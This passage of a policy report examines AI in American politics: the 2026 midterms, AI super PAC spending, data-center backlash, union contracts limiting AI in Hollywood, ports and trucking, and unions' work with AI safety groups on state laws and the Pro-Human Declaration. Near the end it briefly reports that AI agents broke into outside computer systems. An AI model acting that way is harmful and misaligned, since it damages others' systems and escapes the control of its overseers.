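Leicht expects this to change, with the Democrats becoming the party that opposes AI. AI threatens office work more than manual work and junior staff more than senior staff, so it should hit hardest among young people in cities, who tend to vote Democratic. Democrats would then have anxious supporters demanding action, while Republicans could dismiss the losses as other people's problem. Some Republican voters might enjoy watching well-paid professionals on the coasts lose their jobs.

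Leicht adds that opposing AI fits what economically populist Democrats already say about large corporations. Republicans would find it hard to take the same position after appearing in public with so many technology executives, and a party cannot easily campaign against something that spread while it was in power.

The fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations partly supports this. But Leicht is unsure how much exposure will matter, because anxiety about losing a job usually affects votes more than actual job losses do, and anxiety may not depend on exposure. For example, a warehouse worker who has never used a chatbot can be as worried as a junior lawyer.

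Leicht found a possible Republican reply in the AI Action Plan, which was that AI might eliminate some office jobs but building its infrastructure would create blue-collar ones. The party could point blue-collar voters to new construction jobs in Republican states, and the message fit with its tariffs, which it also defended as a way to bring back factory work. A Goldman Sachs estimate that data centers had added more construction jobs than employers had cut because of AI gave the message some support. By the fall of 2026, however, data centers had become the party's main weakness on AI. Leicht was right about which party would attack the industry, but the attack was mostly about data centers and electricity bills, and only secondarily about jobs.

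Leicht also warned against counting on job losses to produce strong AI regulation. A party can campaign on AI and jobs without concluding that regulation is the answer. Few of the anti-AI measures it could offer to worried workers would help them.

### What the super PACs bought

Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of them spent on AI policy in 2026, each with one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also among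 its largest donors.

Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has backing from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of the money went to elections. AI companies and their investors therefore paid for much of the campaigning on both sides, which makes Public First a poor measure of public anger.

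Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. Fairshake builds up a large fund, attacks a few candidates who want regulation, and supports friendly ones in both parties, to make other politicians afraid to cross it. Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI safety. Bores ran in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which would be two-fifths of everything the networks spent on primaries.

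Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's donors could claim to have beaten a prominent opponent, but Lasher wasn't their ally. The result is also weak evidence of whether Democratic voters care about AI safety, because both leading candidates campaigned on it. In Illinois, technology industry spending had already failed to stop another supporter of regulation. Fortune (2026) reported in March that La Shawn Ford, who had backed state rules for both AI and cryptocurrency, won a House primary after Fairshake spent nearly $2.5 million trying to defeat him.

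The networks became cautious after the New York primary. By late October, they had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races, and Leading the Future was mostly supporting candidates in safe seats. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

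The two networks spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won every safe race, but most of the money spent on competitive races went to losers. High win rates therefore don't show that the spending changed votes. But spending on safe candidates can reward loyalty and make members more willing to listen, so the industry may still have bought some influence in Congress.

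### Candidates who ran on AI in the midterms

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November, taking at least seven Senate seats from Republicans. One of the biggest surprises was in South Carolina, where Democrat Annie Andrews, a doctor, defeated Republican senator Darline Graham. Andrews's ads called the senator "Data Center Darline" and portrayed her as more interested in promoting data centers for Trump than in lowering the cost of living. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, the most they spent on any competitive general election race.

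In Ohio, former senator Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, beat Husted, the sponsor of the bill on electricity costs. Brown accused Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires to bring a huge data center to the state. Nationally, Democratic-aligned campaigns and outside groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, nearly twice the two AI networks' total spending.

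It is hard to tell whether supporting AI lost Republicans their seats without knowing what share of the Republicans who won were also boosters. Newsweek concluded that it did, pointing out that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had booster scores, as did two of the five defeated Republican senators. But if four-fifths of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 12 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if nobody had voted on AI.

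The election was also bad for Republicans of every kind. Democrats won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932 (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*), so an upset in South Carolina doesn't need a special explanation. In exit polls, voters preferred Democrats on almost every issue (Knox 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). Most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost, including those with money from Public First. If voters had been choosing mainly by AI policy, the safety network's candidates should have done better than the industry's.

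Polls seem to disagree about how much AI mattered, but their results can all be true. About four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue, and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found AI in last place among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. In the exit polls behind CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half of voters called data centers a major factor. Someone who voted mainly over the cost of living could also have blamed data centers for a higher electricity bill, and would count toward the CBS figure but not Buchanan's.

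Most voters who opposed a data center in their own community voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still voted overwhelmingly for their own party, so few of them can have cared enough about it to switch parties. Their opposition might matter more in a Republican primary, where they could vote for a critic of AI without helping a Democrat.

When Buchanan asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, his respondents also put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. They were less clear about what a crackdown should achieve. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said voters felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control", and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, thought the election was about "costs and corruption", with data center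 builders getting tax breaks while everyone else paid more for power.

On election night Brown told supporters, "I do not work for data centers." *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes this line and similar ones from other winners. A senator who keeps that promise will be careful about subsidies and electricity prices, but could still vote either way on wage insurance for displaced workers or safety tests for frontier models.

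## How unions have fought generative AI

Unions that can shut down an employer's business can demand limits on AI as a condition of returning to work, without waiting for Congress to act. Hollywood writers and actors did this in 2023, and East Coast dockworkers did it over port automation a year later. The Teamsters, whose members include truck drivers, took their fight against driverless vehicles to state legislatures. Unions have used much the same methods against generative AI as against automated cranes and driverless trucks.

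### Hollywood writers

The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days, starting on May 2, 2023. The Guild had proposed barring AI from writing or rewriting its members' material. Vice's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI* reports that the studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology instead.

The Guild ended up with much more than meetings. WGA East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA* lists these terms:

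- AI can't write or rewrite "literary material", the contract's term for scripts and similar work, and studios can't use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit.
- A writer may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require it.
- The company must tell writers if any material it gives them contains AI-generated text.
- The Guild keeps the right to argue that training AI on writers' work breaks the contract or the law.

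The first rule only defines literary material, so a studio can still have ChatGPT produce a screenplay, but the result doesn't count as literary material. If the studio then hires someone to fix it, WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* explains, the studio must treat that person as the first writer and can't pay only the rewrite fee. The rule therefore removes much of the saving from starting with an AI draft.

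The contract also set a minimum number of writers for each television season: six for 13 or more episodes, five for 7 to 12, and three for fewer, unless a single writer does every episode. If AI let two people do the work of six, the studio would still have to hire six. But the rule doesn't require studios to make shows, and by 2026 the WGA was reporting that its members had fewer jobs because the industry was shrinking. That year the WGA negotiated a new four-year contract in about three weeks and kept all its AI rules.

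### Actors and their digital replicas

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck the same studios for 118 days, from July 14 to November 9, 2023. Its members feared that a studio could scan an actor once and use the copy forever. The settlement lets studios make such copies, called digital replicas, under certain conditions. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* says a studio must normally give 48 hours' notice before a scan. The studio must also describe each intended use in reasonably specific terms and get a separate signature for it. When it uses the replica in the film it was made for, it must estimate how many days the actor would have worked in person and pay for those days, unless the actor's existing pay already covers them. The actor also gets residuals, which are payments for later showings of the film. Studios can't use replicas of background actors to avoid hiring the number of people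 the contract covers.

Requiring consent for digital replicas protects stars better than unknown actors. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* acknowledges that a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a replica. A star can say no and keep the part, but an unknown actor who says no may lose the job.

Video game performers held out much longer. Their strike began on July 26, 2024, and lasted 320 days, and members approved the contract on July 9, 2025. It requires companies that generate new dialogue with a copy of a performer's voice to pay for each line of roughly ten words. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, companies must also report which characters used replicas, and how they calculated the pay, within 90 days of a game's release. TRT World adds that performers can suspend their consent to new material during a strike, so companies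 can't keep generating it with the replicas of striking performers.

None of this works against a character that AI invents from scratch, since there is nobody to ask or pay. The 2023 film contract required studios only to notify the union and bargain before using one. Then an AI-generated actress called Tilly Norwood attracted much publicity, and the union went into the 2026 talks expecting to ask for a "Tilly Tax", under which a production using a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund what a human would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios refused to consider it.

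They agreed instead not to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. A producer has to show that the synthetic performer adds something even a digital replica of a real actor could not. If the two sides disagree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more in damages than a human actor would have earned. The contract doesn't define the phrase, and the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, argues that the uncertainty will deter studios. The uncertainty could also hurt the union if an arbitrator interprets the phrase loosely. The contract won 91 percent of the members' vote, but turnout was only 19 percent.

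### Dockworkers

In October 2024, 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) shut down ports on the East and Gulf Coasts for three days. They returned to work after employers offered a 62 percent raise over six years, but the two sides still had to settle automation by January 15, 2025, which they did a week early. ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen’s Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025) reports that nearly 99 percent voted for the contract, and credits Donald Trump, who had met the union's leaders in December and backed them against automation.

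The contract, which the employers' group USMX publishes in full, comes closer to a ban on AI than anything the Hollywood unions won. Employers may not use automation, AI or quantum computing to do clerical work. They may not build fully automated terminals, meaning ones "devoid of human interaction", or use remotely operated cranes to load and unload ships. The union kept the ban on full automation that was already in the 2018 contract.

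Before using other new technology, an employer has to agree with the union on how many people will run it. The local parties get 120 days to negotiate. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute, then it goes to an arbitrator whose decision is final. The union can therefore delay a machine by half a year or more but can't always stop it. An employer that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it won't admit the violation, the union may stop work.

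Employers also gained the right to add remotely operated cranes that stack containers in the yard, with at least one operator per crane when the port is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Fortune (2025) cited a source close to the talks who said the ports had gained more leeway to modernize in exchange for hiring workers whenever they did.

The West Coast dockworkers' union has let employers automate terminals since 2008 in return for what the employers' association, PMA, calls substantial benefits, including a pay guarantee. The East Coast union instead bargained mainly to restrict automation.

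### Driverless vehicles

The Teamsters have mainly demanded a human in every self-driving truck or taxi. In January 2023, more than 100 members joined a California legislator to announce a bill requiring a human driver in self-driving semitrucks (Fortune, 2023). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, along with a second version in 2024. By June 2025, the union was backing similar bills in Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. In October 2025, Boston city councilors proposed keeping driverless taxis off the streets until the city had studied their effect on drivers' jobs, and requiring a human operator on board after that (Bloomberg Government, *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo*, 2025).

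The Teamsters have done better at blocking bills than at passing them. In several states, companies can't run driverless vehicles until a new law allows it, so the union only needs to stop bills from passing. Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* credits the union with helping to defeat such bills in six states in 2026, including Maryland, Missouri and Washington. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul dropped a plan to legalize robotaxis in parts of the state. Trump took the dockworkers' side on ports, but his administration supports the driverless vehicle industry. No federal law on driverless vehicles had passed by May 2026.

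Fear of accidents has helped the Teamsters more than sympathy for drivers has. In a January 2026 poll of Illinois voters that the Teamsters (2026) published, nearly two-thirds opposed allowing any driverless vehicles on the state's roads, and 78 percent opposed driverless heavy trucks. Most named public safety as their top concern. The poll should be read with some caution because the union is campaigning on the issue, but the results suggest why Teamsters leaders talk about crashes as often as wages. If driverless trucks prove safer than human drivers, the union will lose its most popular argument, even though its members' jobs will be in just as much danger.

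### Why contracts don't reach AI developers

The same few tools appear in most of these disputes:

| Tool | Example |
|---|---|
| Consent | An actor signs separately for each use of a digital replica |
| Pay | A game company pays for every line a copied voice speaks |
| Notice | A studio tells writers which material came from AI |
| Minimum staffing | A long television season has at least six writers |
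| Human review | Port clerks check every truck at the gate in real time, not from a recording |

Most of these measures make AI more expensive or slower to introduce. For example, a self-driving truck that must carry a paid safety driver saves its owner little on wages. But all of them regulate the employer that uses AI, so the company that built the model doesn't have to change anything.

American labor law requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions. They can refuse to discuss other topics, and a union can't lawfully strike over those topics. SAG-AFTRA's lawyers think AI falls partly into each category, with no clear line between them. If engineers at an AI company formed a union, they could make the company bargain over their hours but probably not over which models it builds or how it tests them.

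A contract also binds only the employers who sign it. SAG-AFTRA told members that a ban on AI could have had unintended consequences, because the union has no control over companies it doesn't bargain with. If union studios gave up AI, a startup without a union contract could still use it to make films.

The Hollywood unions have come closest to affecting AI developers directly in their bargaining over training data. In 2023, none of them won a ban on training AI with their members' work. The 2026 contracts require a studio to notify the union if it licenses that work to train a commercial AI system, and to discuss the deal, including any payment, if the union asks. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the actors' version, which covers only paid licenses to outside companies. The union can't veto the license, and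 the notice requirement doesn't apply when a developer copies films without one.

The unions have therefore also gone to court. In October 2026, the WGA and SAG-AFTRA joined other entertainment unions in a brief supporting the *New York Times* in its copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI. A victory for the *Times* could make training data more expensive and slow some developers. It would do little to reduce catastrophic risk, because a model trained entirely on licensed scripts and newspapers could still help someone carry out a cyberattack.

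### From contracts to politics

Most American workers have no union contract, so unions that want to protect them need laws. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, set up a task force on state AI laws in July 2025, just after the Senate rejected a proposal to ban such laws for ten years. The task force planned to write model bills for states to copy. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces*, its co-chair Lorena Gonzalez said AI must not become "our next NAFTA". In the same article, Rob Atkinson, who heads a technology policy group, called the effort "Luddite-inspired" and urged unions to ask for better programs for displaced workers instead.

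In October 2025 the AFL-CIO launched its Workers First Initiative on AI, which combines a set of principles with a national program to educate and mobilize members. The principles call for bargaining over AI and for enforceable rules on employers. According to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they also call for workers to have a say in research and development, which is the closest the program comes to influencing how companies build AI.

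The federation often calls its demands "AI safety". Gonzalez said at the launch that unregulated AI was an existential threat to humanity as well as to workers. But the dangers the AFL-CIO describes are mostly production quotas set by algorithms, lost jobs and invasions of privacy. A politician who promises the unions AI safety could keep that promise by requiring a human to review dismissals, as a California bill that Newsom vetoed would have done. Unions have spent little effort on testing frontier models, apart from some joint work with AI safety groups.

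Much of the discussion at the AFL-CIO's June 2026 convention in Minneapolis was about AI. In a resolution, delegates told elected leaders that they could stand with Big Tech or with working people, but not both. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* describes this as a message to potential 2028 presidential candidates, though the federation had invited none of them, to avoid making the event too political. Leaders at the convention also opposed the moratorium on data centers that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want, partly because construction unions expect jobs from building them.

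It is unclear how much ignoring the message will hurt a candidate. North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention* lists support for collective bargaining as a condition for labor's endorsement, but lists no such condition for AI. Its AI goals include stopping employers from replacing workers without protections, limiting workplace surveillance, and requiring employers to bargain over new technology. A candidate could accept all of these goals without taking a position on frontier AI.

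### How strong the unions are

The AFL-CIO represents nearly 15 million workers, more than when its current leaders took office in 2022. But much of that growth came from the return of the Service Employees International Union, whose 2.1 million members were already unionized. Only about 10 percent of American workers belong to a union, according to Ground News' *AFL-CIO president aims to unionize 2 million workers in 5 years* (2026). The federation wants to add at least 2 million members by 2032. If unions lose no members in the meantime, that would raise the unionized share of the country's roughly 150 million employees by little more than one percentage point.

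Automation may make this harder. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to industrial robots across 15 western European countries between 2002 and 2018. Most of these countries publish only a national membership rate, so the researchers had to estimate regional rates. They used survey data to estimate how likely different types of people were to join a union, based on age, gender, education, occupation, industry and region, and census data to count how many people of each type lived in each region. When a region's exposure to robots rose by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread in the data, union membership fell by about a third of a standard deviation.

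Robots reduced union membership mainly by moving jobs from factories to services, where fewer workers belong to unions. Agnolin and colleagues found no clear evidence that membership fell within the industries that added robots. For example, a region with 200 factory workers, half of them in a union, and 800 service workers, a tenth of them in a union, would have 180 union members, or 18 percent of its workers. If robots pushed 100 people from factories into services and membership rates in each industry stayed the same, the region would have 140 members, or 14 percent. A union could therefore keep the same share of workers in every remaining factory and still lose much of its political influence in the region.

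AI may not repeat this pattern. It threatens office work, and few American office workers in private companies belong to unions, so unions would lose few members if those workers lost their jobs. The greater danger to unions is in government offices. A resolution submitted to the August 2026 convention of AFSCME, the main union for state and local government workers, accused officials of using AI as an excuse to cut jobs and outsource services (AFSCME's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026)).

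National membership figures are also a poor guide to who can win a strike. The writers and dockworkers won because employers couldn't easily make television or unload ships without them. Call center workers have much less leverage if their employer can send the calls abroad or to a chatbot. Young people who can't find a first job have none, since they have no employer to strike against. A minimum staffing rule can help them by forcing a company to keep hiring, but only in an industry where a union is already strong enough to win one.

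## What unions and AI safety advocates have done together

Labor unions and AI safety groups have endorsed some of the same bills, signed some of the same statements and spoken at the same events. There is little sign that they have paid for lobbying together. Signing a statement is a very small commitment for a union. Endorsing a bill is a slightly larger one, because it puts the union on record with legislators and a governor whose help it will want on other bills. Lobbying takes paid staff who could be working on wages or layoffs, so it would be the best evidence that a union treats catastrophic AI risk as its own problem.

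### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most powerful models take precautions against mass-casualty disasters. Its sponsors, as California calls the outside groups that promote a bill, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice (later Encode) and Economic Security Project Action.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis of SB 1047 lists only one union among the bill's supporters, the California branch of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU). Most of the other supporters were AI safety organizations and small technology companies. No union opposed the bill, and the opposition came from business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce.

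The bill passed the Assembly on August 28 with 48 votes, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). While Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign it, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA wrote to him in support. More than 120 actors and producers did too, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*. Government Technology reported that SAG-AFTRA leaders also signed the actors and producers' letter. The bill did not cover digital replicas or scripts, so the union was supporting a safety measure that gave its members no special protection at work.

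Another letter asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), a professional association rather than a union, posted the letter on its website. Newsom signed AB 2013, which was closer to the performers' own interests, and vetoed SB 1047 on September 29.

### SB 53

A year later California tried again with SB 53, a narrower bill based on advice from experts Newsom had convened after the veto. Labor support was broader this time. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists as supporters the California Federation of Labor Unions (the state branch of the AFL-CIO), SEIU California and a district council of the Iron Workers, alongside groups such as Redwood Research and the Existential Risk Observatory. Again, no union opposed the bill. Ironworkers build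 the frames of large buildings, including data centers, but SB 53 did not limit construction.

The bill offered labor more than protection from catastrophe. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes protections for employees who report dangers at AI companies. The bill also gave unions three of the 14 seats on a group that would plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The group would have to recommend how CalCompute could prioritize employing the state's existing public workforce, which includes many SEIU members. But the group would have no authority over frontier AI developers, so unions gained no formal role in overseeing them.

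Before the final votes, legislators weakened the bill to meet industry objections. They removed a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Some union endorsements may therefore have been for a stronger bill than the one that passed.

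The Senate approved the amended bill on September 13 by 29 votes to 8, and it became law on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). This is the clearest case of unions and AI safety groups backing a frontier AI bill that became law. It is much less clear that union support decided the outcome. The bill needed 21 votes in the Senate, so it would still have passed if eight of its supporters had not voted. Anthropic had also endorsed it, making it harder for opponents to argue that no frontier developer could accept it.

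Newsom's signature on SB 53 mattered more than the legislature's votes, since he had vetoed the previous bill. Unions may have helped persuade him, but he vetoed a bill they had made a higher priority, SB 7, on human review of dismissals. Unions of nurses, teachers, firefighters, machinists and state employees had urged him to sign SB 7 in a letter dated October 3, published by the digital rights group EFF (2025). None of these unions is listed under its own name as a supporter of SB 53, although the state federation represents some of them. If Newsom was willing to disappoint so many unions on workplace software, he probably didn't sign SB 53 mainly to please them.

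Union leaders kept pressing for workplace rules. In February 2026, union officials from Nevada and other states with early Democratic primaries told Newsom he would have to be tougher on the technology industry to win their support for a presidential campaign, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026). They wanted limits on AI at work and protection from job losses. Threatening to withhold support in a presidential primary puts much more pressure on a politician than adding a name to a list of supporters, and the unions used that threat for their own bills.

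### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, without much visible help from unions. The act requires the largest developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents. The state Senate passed it on June 12, 2025, with almost no opposition (Andrews, *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*), and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The sponsors' announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), describes a victory over millions of dollars of industry lobbying but doesn't credit any union.

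Unions in New York seem to have neither campaigned for the bill nor opposed it. But Mario Cilento, the president of the New York State AFL-CIO, praised a different AI law, the LOADinG Act, for making state agencies disclose how they use AI and for protecting the state's own workforce.

The closest thing to a labor endorsement came from Dance/NYC, an arts organization. Its *Urge Governor Hochul to Sign the RAISE Act for AI Protections* (2025) told dance workers that they needed safeguards against the theft of their creative work. The RAISE Act deals with dangers such as biological weapons and automated crime, so it does little to prevent that theft, which was part of Dance/NYC's reason for supporting it.

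RAISE shows that a frontier AI bill can become law without a union campaign, at least in a state whose legislature already favors regulation. Unions could still affect the outcome where the votes are closer.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026 unions and AI safety groups published a joint statement of what they wanted from AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, organized the effort. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes how the participants wrote the text at a series of workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. Religious organizations and conservative media figures also took part.

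*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles. Its labor signers include the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the federation's technology policy arm. The AFL-CIO itself didn't sign. The AI safety groups that signed were the Future of Life Institute, Encode, ControlAI and Pause AI. Individual endorsers include AFT president Randi Weingarten, SAG-AFTRA general counsel Jeffrey Bennett, Steve Bannon, and David Autor, one of the economists who studied the China shock.

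The declaration's strongest demand is a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people at nearly everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that companies could build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public strongly supported building it. The declaration also calls for off-switches, independent review before companies develop systems they might not be able to control, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

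The document is much vaguer about work. It warns of a "race to replace" people in most jobs, says that the benefits of AI should be widely shared, and calls for democratic support for decisions about how AI changes work. It doesn't mention unions, collective bargaining, retraining or layoffs. By signing it, the unions asked for more on AI safety and less on jobs than they had on their own. A few months earlier, Ed Wytkind, the Tech Institute's interim director, had described the AFL-CIO's own program as "a positive vision for new AI-enabled technologies".

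The unions' signatures might show real concern about superintelligence, or only that signing was easy. The declaration's website invites organizations to endorse it, and the list has grown to include the San Joaquin River Club, a travel website and many small businesses. A union can sign without paying anything or promising to support a particular bill. But its leaders may have to explain the signature to members who work for technology companies or hope for jobs building data centers.

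FLI also published a poll of 1,004 likely voters, in which 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The result suggests union leaders ran little risk of offending the public by signing. It doesn't show how many voters would accept slower growth or more expensive products in exchange for a prohibition.

The alliance looks mostly American. European AI safety groups signed the declaration, including France's CeSIA and PauseAI Spain, but no European or British union did. European unions have other ways to influence AI at work, since many bargain for whole industries and deal regularly with governments. They may need new allies less than American unions do.

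### The letter to Congress

In May 2026, labor groups wrote a letter to Congress and AI safety groups signed it, reversing their earlier roles. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, led the letter with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other organizations. The institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) gives the full text and signers. The AFL-CIO itself signed this time, as did SEIU, the AFT, the Writers Guild of America West and the main unions for communications, food and government workers. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which both campaign for rules on advanced AI, were among the original signers. FLI joined after the letter went to Congress.

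The letter asked for federal protection against the ways employers use AI, with a focus on workers' rights and livelihoods. It also urged House Democrats' new commission on AI to listen to members who understood labor issues. It cited polls showing that voters in both parties wanted AI safety measures, but it didn't ask for safety tests on frontier models or mention biological weapons or loss of control.

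The table compares the main organizations' positions on SB 53 and the two statements.

| Organization | SB 53 (2025) | Declaration (March 2026) | Letter to Congress (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO | State federation supported it | Tech Institute only | Signed |
| SEIU | California branch supported it | Not listed | Signed |
| AFT | Not listed | Signed | Signed |
| SAG-AFTRA | Not listed | Signed | Not listed |
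| Encode | Sponsored it | Signed | Signed |
| FLI | Supported it | Signed | Signed after delivery |
| Pause AI | Not listed | Signed | Not listed |

Encode and FLI are the only organizations here that took part in all three. SEIU, the first union to support SB 1047, endorsed both California bills but not the declaration. This suggests it was more comfortable with specific rules for developers than with a ban on superintelligence. Pause AI signed the declaration but not the letter about workers.

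Unions and AI safety groups agreed most firmly on opposing federal preemption of state laws. The letter said federal law should be "a floor, not a ceiling", leaving states free to pass stronger rules. AI safety groups had just won frontier AI laws in California and New York, and unions were promoting state laws on workplace software. Preemption could override both kinds of law, so each side had a practical reason to defend the other's ability to seek state laws.

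The letter probably didn't change many votes on preemption. By its own account, attempts to block state AI laws had already failed several times because members of both parties opposed them. It asked Congress to keep rejecting such attempts and to pass new worker protections.

Each side also kept its own budget. In February, FLI launched an advertising campaign, worth up to $8 million, aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House had fiercely criticized FLI, accusing it of doomerism that would help China. A union that helped pay for FLI's advertisements would probably have attracted the same criticism. In late March, the AFL-CIO sponsored its own meeting in Washington, where labor leaders and lawmakers discussed how to respond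 to AI's threat to jobs, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026).

### The Pro-Human Assembly

FLI brought many of the declaration's supporters to Washington on September 15, 2026, for the all-day Pro-Human Assembly. The event was well timed, coming a few days after the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower AI development and seven weeks before the midterm elections.

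Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon appeared together at this conference but disagreed sharply about how to deal with China, Curi reported from the event in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026). Weingarten took part in a panel, and a photograph of her at the conference accompanies the American Federation of Teachers' *AI safety must be the priority* (2026).

The organizers had also announced Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over safety fears. The day before the event, Curi (2026) wrote in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* that Coxon would speak in person and that Weingarten would be one of several labor leaders on stage. The program also included Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, Democratic representative Greg Casar, and Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act. Neither of Curi's articles mentions AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler, so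 her participation is unconfirmed.

The most concrete result was Sanders's announcement that he and Casar would introduce a bill the following week to ban the development of superintelligence, a ban the declaration had already demanded. That gave the declaration's union signers a specific bill they could endorse. But Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, and the two sponsors were among its most left-wing members.

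That weekend, House Speaker Mike Johnson had ruled out a moratorium on AI, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Johnson supported some guardrails but thought companies, not Congress, should be responsible for safety. The AI bill closest to a House vote that week was the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was about electricity bills. The assembly showed Congress support from unions, churches, the left and the right, but there is no evidence that it changed a vote.

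### Weingarten's call for a pause

Weingarten's demands changed considerably over the fall. In an interview before the assembly, she said she wanted politicians to promise "to make safety as important as innovation". She cited an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft as an example of progress. It keeps students' data from being used to train AI and gives teachers more information about how the technology works. That kind of safety concerns privacy in schools and wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

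Five days after the event, Weingarten went much further in her column for the AFT. VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* quotes her as writing that warnings of rogue AI agents wiping out humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction". Then, on December 1, Weingarten's *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (2026) called for an immediate pause in developing and deploying frontier AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, until there were enforceable safeguards verified by independent experts. It also called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems modify themselves to become more capable.

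The declaration had already opposed AI systems that could improve themselves without human control, so working with safety advocates may have influenced Weingarten's position. She could also have reached it from the news, since AI agents had broken into outside computer systems that summer and some industry leaders wanted to slow down. A pause could affect models already in development, while a ban on superintelligence might not affect companies for years.

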